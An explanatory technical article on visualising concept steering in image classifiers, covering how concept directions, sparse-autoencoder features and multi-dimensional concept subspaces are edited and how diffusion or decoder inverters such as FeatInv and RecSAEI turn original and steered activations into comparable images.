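# Showing concept steering as an image: inverting changed activations in image classifiers

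## Why steering a classifier needs a second model to be seen

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, including toucan and indigo bunting. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The last layer's numbers are the scores, and those in between are called activations. Researchers sometimes study what a classifier responds to by steering it, which means changing its activations along a direction they take to represent some visual property and then looking at the output.

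A list of altered scores reveals little about what the change meant in visual terms. A second model can turn activations back into pictures, so that a researcher can compare the picture from the original activations with the picture from the steered ones. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) uses a decoder that produces the picture directly, in a method called RecSAEI.

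### Encoder, head and concept

A classifier can be split in two at any inner layer the researcher chooses. The encoder, f, is the part before the split and turns an image x into activations φ = f(x). The head, g, is the rest of the classifier and turns those activations into class scores g(φ). *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes vision systems in general in a similar way, as an encoder followed by a part specific to the task, such as naming a bird species or labeling every pixel of a street scene.

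In many networks φ still has a spatial layout. ResNet50, an older but very common classifier, turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid just before its final steps, with 2,048 numbers at each position. This grid is called a feature map, and each of its 49 vectors corresponds roughly to one region of the image. The head averages the 49 vectors and computes the scores from the result.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a patch token, that passes through its layers. Many transformers add a [CLS] token, a vector that isn't tied to any one region and gathers information from all the patches. DINOv3, one of the encoders in Gu and colleagues' experiments, turns a 256 × 256 pixel image into 256 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each, plus a [CLS] token.

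A concept, in this literature, is a visual property, such as a white tail or a striped texture, that is assumed to correspond to a direction in the space of activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) gave a simple way to find such a direction in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For "striped", you run pictures of striped things (a few dozen can be enough) and random pictures through f, then fit a linear boundary between the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is the direction for "striped". Neukirch and colleagues let a concept be a subspace, meaning several directions at once. For photographs of the indigo bunting, they used three concepts, which they associate with the sky and background, the bird's head and breast, and branches and leaves. Gu and colleagues take their directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites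 activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

With a direction v in hand, steering in its simplest form is

φ′ = φ + αv,

where α is the steering strength and a negative α weakens the concept. The two central methods use variants of this: Neukirch and colleagues shrink the part of φ that lies in the concept's subspace, and Gu and colleagues scale an SAE feature up or down.

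None of this guarantees that v represents the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so they typically repeat the fit 500 times to filter out meaningless ones. Even a stable direction can have a misleading name. When they fitted one to pictures of CEOs and used it to rank photographs of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. A researcher who steers along the "CEO" direction may well be steering along something closer to "business suit", and would want to see that.

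### Why the output does not show it

The effect of steering a language model is often visible in its output. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic strengthened a single feature inside its model Claude 3 Sonnet, one that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and let the public talk to the modified model. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model advised a user with ten dollars to spend to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge in fog. Text can express almost any concept that someone might steer, so people could tell which concept Anthropic had strengthened without using a second model.

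Suppose instead that someone weakens a direction in a bird classifier, and the score for one species falls while the score for a similar species rises. The direction matters for telling the two apart, but it could represent the colour of the tail, its shape, the spread wings of a bird in flight, or the sky that tends to surround a flying bird. Weakening any of these would lower the same score. Gu and colleagues make the general point that a changed prediction does not by itself identify the visual property behind it.

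Researchers usually interpret a direction by collecting the photographs on which it is most active and looking for what they share. These photographs usually have too much in common to show which shared property the direction represents. For example, Gu and colleagues show two SAE features that respond to nearly the same regions of nearly the same images, although one relates to whether a pattern is present and the other to how dense it is.

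Some vision encoders have a text output because their developers have attached them to a language model. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use this output to describe SAE features. They feed the encoder a blank white image, add one feature's direction at every position, and ask the language model to describe the image. From the photographs that most activated one feature, the language model had produced the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With steering on the blank image, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with small dark berries and did not mention a bird. This is an advantage of steering, but on average the descriptions from steering alone were worse. Ferrando and colleagues generated images from each description and checked how often such an image activated the feature more than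 a random photograph did. With the encoder of Google's Gemma 3, the figure was 0.675 for steering and 0.723 to 0.791 for descriptions from photographs, where 0.5 is chance. Combining steering with photographs worked best, at up to 0.838. A plain classifier has no language model attached, so using this method on one would require further training.

### The inverter and its baseline

An inverter, D, is any procedure that produces an image from activations. It turns the original activations φ into the unedited reconstruction, D(φ), and the steered activations φ′ into the steered reconstruction, D(φ′). The difference between these two images is the evidence of what steering changed.

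Both central methods compare D(φ′) with D(φ) rather than with the original photograph x, because D makes changes of its own. Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs from untouched activations and fed the results back into the classifier. The reconstruction received the same top class as the photograph in only 63 percent of cases with ResNet50, and in 81 percent with SwinV2, a more recent, transformer-based model. Someone who compared x with D(φ′) would mistake all of those differences for effects of the concept. D(φ) is a better reference because it has been through the same inverter and carries much the same distortions. Neukirch and colleagues also start the diffusion model from the same random noise for both images, since different noise would by itself give different pictures.

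The cancellation is only approximate. It relies on D making similar errors for φ and φ′, which is plausible when the two are close but less plausible as the steering strength grows.

### Why there is no single correct image

An inverter is not the encoder run backwards. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, ResNet50's last feature map of 100,352, and the average that the head computes from it of 2,048, so different images have to end up with the same or nearly the same activations. Training makes the activations even more alike, because a classifier should recognise a toucan whether it is in sun or in shade.

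Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, made this visible. They took the 1,000 numbers that an early classifier computes just before it turns them into class probabilities, and produced five different images from them, all practically equivalent from the model's point of view. Their inverter is a search for the image x̂ that minimises

‖f(x̂) − φ‖² + λR(x̂).

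The first term measures how far the activations of x̂ lie from the target. R penalises images that do not look like photographs (for instance, because neighbouring pixels differ sharply), and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Many images make the first term small, so which one comes out depends on R.

Without R, an image can match the target activations almost perfectly and still show a viewer nothing useful. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues compared networks with human perception. They started from white noise and adjusted the pixels until a network's activations matched those of a photograph, without requiring the image to look natural. For late layers the match was close, and the networks classified the resulting images as accurately as the photographs. People sorting the same images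 into 16 categories did little better than chance, and many of the images still looked like noise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms the result for late layers of single networks, in a set of models that includes a vision transformer.

Every usable inverter relies on knowledge about natural images from outside the classifier. A trained inverter gets this knowledge from its training photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network to produce images from activations and recovered colours and rough contours from high layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. A single picture of this kind doesn't show where a detail came from. A goldfish may come out orange because φ retains the colour, or because the goldfish in the training photographs were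 orange. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) notes that researchers long considered it impractical to decode pixels from encoders such as DINOv2, whose training encourages them to ignore shifts in colour. A decoder from 2025 does this accurately for images like those in its training set, but may distort the colours of other images.

Generating several images from the same activations can show which details φ leaves open. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) does this with a diffusion model. Details that vary between the images come from the generator. Details that stay the same suggest information in the activations, although a generator with a strong bias could also fill a gap the same way every time.

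Many different activations can also lead back to one image. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added heavy random noise to the activations of several vision networks and then searched for the best-matching image. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an older classifier, they recovered the original image almost intact even when the noisy activations had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the original ones. Random noise is not a concept direction, so the result does not show how often this happens in steering, but it does mean that D(φ′) can look just like D(φ) even when φ′ and φ differ a good deal. Other activations have no matching image at all, yet an inverter still returns a picture for them. For language models, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steered activations almost surely correspond to no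 prompt.

### Three questions that need separate answers

A convincing pair of images can suggest that the concept has been found, that steering changed it, and that the classifier relies on it, but each of these claims has to be tested with its own comparison.

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| What does the change look like? | the images D(φ) and D(φ′) |
| Did the intended concept move? | the concept's activation in f(D(φ)) and in f(D(φ′)) |
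| Does the classifier use the concept? | the class scores g(φ) and g(φ′) |

The middle row is the round-trip test, which feeds both reconstructions back into the encoder and measures the concept there. The test is needed because D fills in missing details from its training. If white-tailed birds in the training photographs mostly have grey backs, D may add a grey back along with the white tail. D may also produce something that looks like the concept to a person but barely registers in f.

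Whether the classifier uses the concept can be tested with g alone, without reconstructing an image. Kim and colleagues compute how fast a class score rises for a tiny step along v, which can show, for instance, whether the zebra score depends on stripes. Stevens and colleagues suppress an SAE feature and compare the outputs before and after. The classifier may well not use a concept, even one that shows up clearly in the reconstructions. ResNet50's head computes 1,000 scores as weighted sums of 2,048 averaged numbers, so those numbers can change along at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. An inverter that works from the feature map could still turn such a change into a visible difference.

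Experience with language models also gives a reason to separate the question of what activates a feature from the question of what happens when someone activates it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a test of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. One of them responds to discussions of gender bias. Turning it from its lowest to its highest moderate setting raised a measure of gender bias by 10 percent and a measure of age bias by 13 percent, though the feature may not respond to age at all.

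### Encoders without a class head

Part of the evidence comes from general vision encoders rather than classifiers. The two encoders in Gu and colleagues' study, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, turn images into activations for other systems to use and have no list of classes, so in the notation above they supply f without g. SigLIP 2 also lacks a conventional [CLS] token.

This makes little difference for the first two questions, since neither comparison involves g. Such an encoder also needs little added to become a classifier. Bordes and colleagues added a single linear layer to each of four encoders that had learned from unlabelled photographs, and reached 69.1 to 74.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Stevens and colleagues likewise test features of general encoders by adding a task-specific head and watching its output.

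Bordes and colleagues found that encoders trained without labels retain more about an object's background and style than an encoder trained to classify, so a reconstruction from DINOv3 may be richer than one made by the same method from an ordinary classifier. Whether a concept affects a decision also depends on which head is added to the encoder, because two heads can weight the same direction quite differently.

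## Choosing the concept and changing the activations

A researcher can compute a steering direction from labelled pictures, take one from an SAE's dictionary, or find a whole subspace by grouping activations without labels. The choice of layer also matters, because networks learn simple concepts such as colours and edges in early layers and more abstract ones closer to the output, as Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) note in *Navigating Neural Space*. For steered reconstruction, the inverter must also be able to invert the changed activations. Neukirch and colleagues edit the last feature map before the head averages it, and Gu and colleagues edit the patch tokens that enter the encoder's last block.

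### Directions from labelled pictures

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for "white tail" and has one set of bird photographs with white tails and one without. The linear boundary that Kim and colleagues fit between two such sets is an example of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept off the activations. The researcher could also skip the fitting and subtract one average from the other:

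v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

The probe's direction and the difference of means differ when the activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, suppose a layer has only two activations. A white tail raises the first by 1 and doesn't change the second, but lighting makes both rise and fall together, with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8. A good detector corrects for the lighting by subtracting 0.8 times the second activation from the first, so the probe's direction is (1, −0.8). The difference of means is (1, 0), which is the change a white tail causes. Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second activation, which a white tail doesn't do.

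Pahde and colleagues checked this in image classifiers, using concepts they had added to the images. For example, they stamped a text timestamp onto photographs of skin lesions and took the difference between a photograph's activations with and without the stamp as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, while the probe separated the two sets of pictures better. The difference of means is a special case, for yes-or-no labels, of what they call the "pattern" direction. They recommend the pattern for uses that depend on the direction itself, and think a probe may be better for deciding whether a concept is present.

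A probe's direction can still be used for steering. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a version of DINOv3 trained to recognise individual gorillas. Their probe for sex reached an AUROC of 0.91 on gorillas it had not seen, against 0.77 for the difference of means. (AUROC is the chance that a random male picture scores higher than a random female one, so 0.5 is guessing.) When they steered along the probe's direction, the closest match switched from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24 percent of the pictures, compared with under 4 percent for random directions. The AUROCs measure only detection, so they don't show whether the probe's direction steers better than the difference of means.

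*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions with directions built from class averages for steering models that answer questions about images. The task was to change the colour the model perceives in natural photographs. Raw probe directions reached 3.7 percent accuracy on two of the three models, Qwen and Gemma, while directions built from class averages reached at least 84.7 percent on all three. I would therefore start with the difference of means for steering, even where a probe detects the concept better.

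Either kind of direction can also include features that accompany the concept in the labelled pictures, as the "CEO" direction seems to have done with business suits. Nolting and colleagues found another likely example when they mapped which pixels influenced their sex probe. In pictures of females nursing an infant, the infant often contributed, so steering towards "female" might also steer partly towards "infant". Removing such an unwanted feature requires better-matched pictures.

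### Directions that detect but steer the wrong way

Language models show a sharper mismatch between detecting a concept and controlling it, since some directions that detect a concept well suppress it when added. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) searched for such directions among differences of means computed in attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They found some in each of the 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one direction for wealth-seeking had an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the steering strength rose.

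Adding an inverted direction makes the steered head's output look as if the concept were present, but later heads that also detect the concept shift as if it were absent. Torop and colleagues treat this shift as a diagnostic, not an explanation, and used it to decide which heads needed the opposite sign without generating any text. This improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. Because they searched for inverted directions, the 15 combinations show that the problem is widespread across models and concepts, but not what share of directions it affects.

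The direction that controls a behaviour can also differ from the one that detects it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction perfectly separated fake from real cases in a hallucination test, while the direction that changed the model's behaviour reached an AUROC of only about 0.7 as a detector. The angle between the two directions did not predict how steerable the behaviour was.

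How far this applies to steered images depends on the processing between the edit and the image. Neukirch and colleagues pass the edited feature map directly to the diffusion model, so no later classifier layer can reverse the edit. In Gu and colleagues' method, the edited tokens pass through one more transformer block before reaching the decoder, and that block could reverse the edit. With either method, the sign of a direction is worth checking after steering, even if the direction detects the concept almost perfectly.

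### Subspaces from multi-dimensional concept discovery

A single direction may not be enough to represent a concept such as "bird's head", which can vary in colour, shape and angle. *MAxBench* (2026) notes that most steering methods assume one direction per concept, although concepts in language models often have several dimensions. For image classifiers, *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) proposes a way to find subspaces without concept labels. Neukirch and colleagues use MCD to obtain their concepts.

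The user picks a set of pictures, for example all those of one class, and runs them through the encoder. MCD splits each feature map into one vector per position and tries to write every vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Vectors in the same low-dimensional subspace can be built from one another, so MCD groups vectors by which others appear in their combinations, regardless of the distance between them. Within each group, principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation. An estimate of the group's dimension determines how many of these directions to keep, and those span the concept's subspace.

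The concept subspaces usually leave part of the activation space uncovered. MCD therefore adds a remainder, which contains everything perpendicular to all of them. With n concepts, every vector then splits into n + 1 parts:

φ = Σφᵢ = φ₁ + … + φₙ + φₙ₊₁,

where φₙ₊₁ is the remainder. The split is unique as long as no concept's directions can be built from those of the others. Without the remainder, adding the parts back together would delete whatever the concepts fail to cover, and the image would change even if nobody had steered anything.

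To steer concept c, Neukirch and colleagues keep every other part and shrink φ_c to a quarter:

φ′ = Σᵢ≠c φᵢ + 0.25 φ_c = φ − 0.75 φ_c.

They do this at every position of the feature map. Where the concept is hardly present, φ_c is small and the edit changes little. They chose to weaken concepts because strengthening them worked less well.

For a classifier like ResNet50, whose head only averages the vectors and takes weighted sums, the same split shows how the edit changes a class score. If β is the vector of weights for a class and φ̄_c is the average of φ_c over all positions, concept c contributes β · φ̄_c to the score. These contributions add up to the full score, apart from a constant. Cutting the concept to a quarter therefore changes the score by exactly −0.75 β · φ̄_c, which a researcher can calculate before making any image. In one photograph of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues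 found that two concepts, which they interpreted as windows and livery, supplied most of the score, and only the remainder lowered it.

The remainder can still hold much of what the classifier uses. Vielhaben and colleagues measure how much the concepts cover by the share of β's squared length that lies outside the remainder, and in their experiments they added concepts until this share reached 0.5. By that measure, half of the class's weight vector lay outside every concept, so steering the concepts one by one cannot reach that half.

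MCD lets subspaces meet at any angle, because nothing in a classifier's training makes related concepts perpendicular. Vielhaben and colleagues tested whether this helps. They erased the image regions belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant, filled the gaps from the surroundings, and measured the classifier's accuracy. With perpendicular concepts, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept was erased, so the method had found only one concept that mattered. Among the methods that allow other angles, MCD's clustering produced the steepest fall. The drawback of allowing any angle is that φ_c depends on which other concepts are in the set, as the worked example below shows.

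*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) credits MCD as the first method to treat a concept as truly multi-dimensional, but criticizes it for assigning each token to a single subspace rather than a sum of several. This is a fair criticism of the grouping step, where a region that shows both blue feathers and a branch has to join one group. It applies less to steering, because after grouping, MCD splits each vector across all the subspaces.

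### SAE features and the edit formula

An SAE also needs no concept labels, and it offers thousands of candidates at once. Its own encoder turns the activations h of a token into a long list of feature activations z, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the token as

D(z) = Wz + b,

where column w_k of the matrix W is the direction of feature k and b is a constant. Gu and colleagues train dictionaries of 16,384 features for patch tokens, with about 32 features active per token.

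SAE features can be more specific than the classifier's classes. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an SAE on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. For a photograph of a golf ball, the strongest feature responded to the whole ball, another to its surface texture, and two more to parts of the golf club. Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need anyone to label these concepts in advance, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also points out that SAE features need not be exhaustive, so the dictionary may lack the concept a researcher cares about.

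To steer feature k, Gu and colleagues multiply its activation by a factor γ, so that z′_k = γz_k, and leave all other features as they are. The obvious next step would be to replace h with D(z′). But an SAE rebuilds its input imperfectly, so D(z) already differs from h before anyone has edited anything. An image made from D(z′) would mix the effect of the concept with the SAE's errors. They therefore keep h and add only the difference between the two decoder outputs:

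h′ = h + [D(z′) − D(z)] = h + W(z′ − z) = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k.

The constant b cancels, and so does every feature whose activation stayed the same. Setting γ = 1 returns h exactly, γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution, γ = 2 doubles it, and a negative γ reverses its sign.

The same edit is used for language models. *Steering LLMs?* describes a version that computes the SAE's error, h − D(z), and adds it back after decoding the edited features, which gives the same formula. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) also subtracts the unedited decoder output from the edited one, but it amplifies all of an image's active features together. This can strengthen what the encoder has already detected without showing what any single feature means.

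Because the formula multiplies by z_k, it has no effect on a token where the feature is inactive, however large γ is. It can whiten a tail that already activates the feature, but it cannot add the feature to a picture that lacks it. Adding αv, the simplest form of steering, also changes tokens where the feature is inactive, but it can push activations in places where the concept makes no sense.

### A worked example

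Take a token with two numbers, h = (4, 2), and a concept direction w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The amount of h along w is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4, so h splits into a concept part 4w = (2.4, 3.2) and a perpendicular remainder (1.6, −1.2). Shrinking the concept part to 25 percent gives

(0.6, 0.8) + (1.6, −1.2) = (2.2, −0.4).

The SAE formula with γ = 0.25 subtracts 0.75zw from h. If z = 4, this is 3w = (1.8, 2.4), and the result is again (2.2, −0.4). But z comes from the SAE's encoder and can differ from the amount of h along w, because other features may point partly the same way and account for some of that amount. If z = 3, the formula subtracts only 2.25w = (1.35, 1.8) and gives (2.65, 0.2). The amount along w is then 1.75, about 44 percent of the original amount, although γ is still 0.25.

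MCD can give a third answer when there is a second concept. If that concept lies along (1, 0), which is not perpendicular to w, then h can only be written as 2.5w + 2.5(1, 0). Shrinking the first part to a quarter gives (2.875, 0.5). The effect of a "25 percent" setting therefore depends on the method and, within MCD, on the other concepts.

### Which patches to edit

An SAE feature can be weakly active on many patches that have little to do with its meaning. To avoid editing all of them, Gu and colleagues rank the patches by the feature's activation and edit the smallest group that accounts for at least 80 percent of its total activation, with a minimum of four patches.

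If a feature has activations of 12, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1 on six patches and is inactive elsewhere, the total is 25. The top three patches account for 21, which is more than 80 percent, but the four-patch minimum adds the fourth. Each patch covers only 16 × 16 pixels, so the minimum keeps the edit from being tiny when a feature is concentrated in very few patches.

The rule limits where the edit enters, but the image can still change elsewhere. The edited tokens go through the encoder's last block, where patches exchange information, and the decoder produces the whole image from all the tokens.

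### Reaching a [CLS] feature

Features of the [CLS] token are attractive targets because this token often feeds the prediction more directly than any patch. Gu and colleagues train a separate SAE on the final [CLS] tokens of DINOv3. However, their image decoder takes only patch tokens as input, so editing the final [CLS] token would not change the image. They instead edit the patch tokens one block earlier, in a way that should raise or lower the chosen [CLS] feature.

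They begin by asking which patches the feature depends on. If y is the activation of the [CLS] feature and h_p is the token of patch p, the gradient

g_p = ∂y/∂h_p

gives the direction in which a tiny change to that patch raises y fastest. The length of g_p measures how sensitive y is to the patch. They keep the smallest group of patches, P, that holds at least 80 percent of the summed lengths.

Next, they express each gradient in terms of patch features. For each patch feature k, with direction w_k, they compute the sensitivity

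q_p,k = g_p · w_k.

A positive value means that moving the patch along w_k raises the [CLS] feature, and a negative value means that it lowers it.

A patch feature can have a high sensitivity without being present in the image at all. To favour features that are both present and influential, they multiply the sensitivity by the feature's activation z_p,k and add up the sizes over the selected patches:

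σ_k = Σ_p∈P |z_p,k q_p,k|.

Without the absolute values, a feature that helps in one patch and hurts in another could drop out of the ranking. The K features with the highest scores form the set S.

This weighting strongly affects which features are kept. When Gu and colleagues ranked by sensitivity alone and kept 128 features, 96 percent of them were inactive in every selected patch. For one [CLS] feature, the patch feature ranked second with the weighting was only 146th by sensitivity, but its very high activation raised its rank.

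They then combine the chosen directions, patch by patch, in a signed sum:

v_p = Σ_k∈S q_p,k w_k.

If a brown-feather feature lowers the target, its sensitivity is negative, so raising the target means removing some brown. The activations z_p,k help to choose the features but do not set their weights in this sum.

Finally, they fix the size of the edit. They divide every v_p by the length of all the v_p taken together, which gives u_p, and apply

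h′_p = h_p + s‖H‖u_p.

Here ‖H‖ is the length of all the image's patch tokens taken together (the square root of the sum of their squared entries), and s is the steering strength. At s = 0.03, the whole edit is 3 percent as long as the original tokens. Patches with a larger v_p get a larger share of it. A negative s lowers the [CLS] feature instead of raising it.

To check the ranking, Gu and colleagues steered different groups of patch features and measured the average change in the [CLS] feature. It was 7.70 for top-ranked features, 0.23 for random active ones and 0.01 for bottom-ranked ones. Top-ranked features tend to have higher activations and so received larger edits, which explains some of the gap. But relative to the size of the edit, the change was still nearly ten times as large as for random active features.

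A patch feature can rank high without resembling the [CLS] concept. In all three decompositions shown in detail, the same patch feature ranks first, and it represents something like "the object is elsewhere". It is more active on the background than on the bird. Steering it alone changes nearly the whole image, but in the combined edit it acts only on the selected patches and has a much smaller effect.

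### Dense-gradient and contrastive-mean steering

Gu and colleagues compare their direction with two simpler ones. One, dense-gradient steering, skips the patch features and uses g_p in place of v_p, on the same patches and with the same total edit size. For a tiny step, no other edit of that size on those patches would raise the [CLS] feature more. But the gradient can use any combination of the 1,024 numbers in a token, including combinations that real images rarely produce. The signed sum is a filtered version of g_p. If the dictionary's directions were perpendicular unit vectors spanning the whole space, keeping all of them would give back g_p exactly. Keeping only K active ones restricts the edit to directions that the SAE has learned from real images and that are present in this one.

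Contrastive-mean steering uses no gradients. It subtracts the average activations of samples in which the target feature is low from the average of those in which it is high. This is the difference of means with the feature's own activation in place of human labels, so it has the same risk of including whatever else the high-scoring samples have in common. In round-trip tests, the combined patch features controlled the [CLS] feature more reliably than either alternative.

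## Training a diffusion model to turn activations into images

Neukirch and colleagues turned the original and steered feature maps into pictures with an inverter, FeatInv, which they built by adding an input for feature maps to an existing image generator. The generator could already produce realistic pictures, so it only had to learn which pictures go with which feature maps.

### The image generator

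The generator is MiniSD, a variant of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion that produces images of 256 × 256 pixels. An autoencoder first compresses the image to a latent, a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position. The diffusion process runs on this grid, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels.

A diffusion model learns by predicting noise. If z₀ is the latent of a photograph and ε is random noise, the noisy latent at step t is

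z_t = a_t z₀ + b_t ε,

where a_t shrinks and b_t grows as t increases. At small t the photograph is still clear, and at the largest t almost nothing of it remains. A network that can predict ε from z_t can also make new pictures, by removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. Neukirch and colleagues use 50 such steps per image.

### Connecting the feature map

MiniSD accepts text but has no input for a classifier's activations. FeatInv adds one using ControlNet, a method for controlling image generators with extra inputs such as depth maps, outlines or body poses. ControlNet freezes the original generator and adds a trainable copy of the first half of its denoising network. The copy receives the extra input, and the frozen network adds the copy's outputs to its own intermediate results.

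The layers that connect the copy to the frozen network start with all their weights at zero. Suppose one of them multiplies a signal a from the copy by a weight w and adds wa to the frozen network. With w = 0 it adds nothing, so at the start of training the combined system produces exactly the same images as MiniSD. Randomly initialised weights would disturb the working generator from the first step. The layer can still learn when w = 0, because the effect of a small change in w is proportional to a, which isn't zero. Once the first update makes w nonzero, the copy begins to learn too.

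Feature maps also need to be resized. ControlNet shrinks a depth map, which usually has as many pixels as the image, to the size of the latent. A classifier's last feature map is coarser than the latent, so FeatInv enlarges it with a small encoder. The encoder uses bilinear interpolation, which fills the new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours, and then applies a few convolutional layers. For ResNet50, it turns a 7 × 7 × 2,048 feature map into a 32 × 32 × 320 one. The 32 × 32 grid matches the latent, and the 320 channels match the first layers of MiniSD's denoising network.

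Interpolation adds no spatial detail, since the larger grid still comes from 49 vectors. But it keeps each vector in its place, so a vector from the top left of the photograph mainly affects the top left of the reconstruction. Neukirch and colleagues also tried an attention-based encoder, which has to learn where each vector belongs. They tested it on SwinV2, a transformer, where they expected the choice between the two methods to matter most. The reconstructions were clearly worse, and the classifier's top class stayed the same in 55 percent of them, compared with 81 percent for interpolation.

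### The training objective

For each training photograph x, the training program computes the feature map φ = f(x), compresses x to z₀, picks a random t and adds noise. The network then predicts that noise from the noisy latent, the step t, a text prompt p and the enlarged feature map e(φ). Training minimises

E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, p, e(φ))‖²,

the average squared difference between the true noise ε and the predicted noise ε_θ. Only the ControlNet parts and the small encoder change. The classifier and MiniSD stay as they were.

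This objective makes the network use the feature map φ because φ helps most when the latent z_t is nearly all noise. At that point, z_t contains little information about the bird's position or the sky's colour, but φ may contain both.

The prompt is neutral and doesn't name the object, because including "indigo bunting" could make a blue bird appear in the picture even if φ contained no information about one.

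If training worked perfectly, the inverter would draw its pictures from the distribution of natural images that have the activations φ. Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe (2026), in *Show Me What You Don’t Know*, write this distribution as

p(x | φ) ∝ p(x) if f(x) = φ, and 0 otherwise.

Every reconstruction would then have exactly the activations φ, and any two would differ only in details that φ doesn't determine. Real inverters don't achieve this, and the noise-prediction objective doesn't directly measure how far off they are, because it never feeds a finished picture back into the classifier. Rousselot and colleagues propose adding a term that feeds the picture back and penalises the squared distance between its activations and φ. In their experiments with coloured digits, this brought trained generators closer to the target. For diffusion models, however, the term takes a lot of computation,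 because each training step would have to run the denoising process to produce a picture to compare.

### Cost

Training one FeatInv model takes three passes over ImageNet, or about 45 to 60 hours on two NVIDIA L40 graphics processors. Neukirch and colleagues trained roughly five times as many models before they settled on this design.

Each model inverts one layer of one network. Viewing a concept at three layers would take three inverters, or around 270 to 360 processor-hours if every layer needs the same compute. A newly trained version of the same architecture may also need its own inverter. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) tests this with a different method, which fits its inversion maps to a particular trained network. On the ResNet18 they were fitted to, the maps gave images with a pixel similarity to the original of 0.94 and 0.88 in two cases, where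 1 is a perfect match. With maps from another trained ResNet18, the similarity fell to about zero. FeatInv might transfer better, and Neukirch and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing inverter for each new network to save time.

Neukirch and colleagues have released the weights of their inverter for the last feature map of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so anyone who wants to study that feature map can skip the training. Their 10,000 test reconstructions took about 12 hours on a single processor, or just over four seconds per image.

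### How close the reconstructions come

Neukirch and colleagues took the 10,000 photographs for their reconstruction test from ImageNet's validation set, ten for each class, and had not used them for training. They compared each reconstruction's feature map with the original one, position by position, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. The reported figure is the median over all positions.

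They also checked whether the classifier's top class for the photograph was still its top class for the reconstruction, or at least among its top five. Their May 2025 manuscript gives these results. "Full map" means the inverter received the whole feature map, and "average" means it received only the average of the map's vectors. FID measures image quality, and lower is better.

| Network | Input to the inverter | Cosine similarity | Same top class | Top class among top five | FID |
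|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | full map | 0.40 | 63% | 87% | 12.32 |
| ConvNeXt | full map | 0.61 | 76% | 94% | 7.14 |
| SwinV2 | full map | 0.57 | 81% | 95% | 11.56 |
| ResNet50 | average | 0.09 | 22% | 47% | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt | average | 0.18 | 18% | 42% | 31.01 |
| SwinV2 | average | 0.14 | 23% | 47% | 36.21 |

With full maps, the reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely resemble the originals, often down to colours and small details. This is surprising, since nobody trained either network to preserve an image's appearance. ResNet50's reconstructions put the right kinds of things in the right places but often get colours and textures wrong, as in the paper's toucan example.

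Neukirch and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to differences between the networks' activations. A second ResNet50, with the same architecture but a newer training recipe, had a similarity of 0.50 and kept the same top class 68 percent of the time. This gives their explanation some support, because it shows that training affects how well a network's activations can be inverted. The comparison with SwinV2 is harder to interpret because SwinV2 takes images of 384 × 384 pixels and produces a 12 × 12 grid, so its inverter receives 144 vectors per image instead of 49.

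ConvNeXt has the higher cosine similarity, but SwinV2 has the higher class agreement. This can happen because some differences between activations have no effect on a classifier's output and others change it a lot, while cosine similarity weights them all equally.

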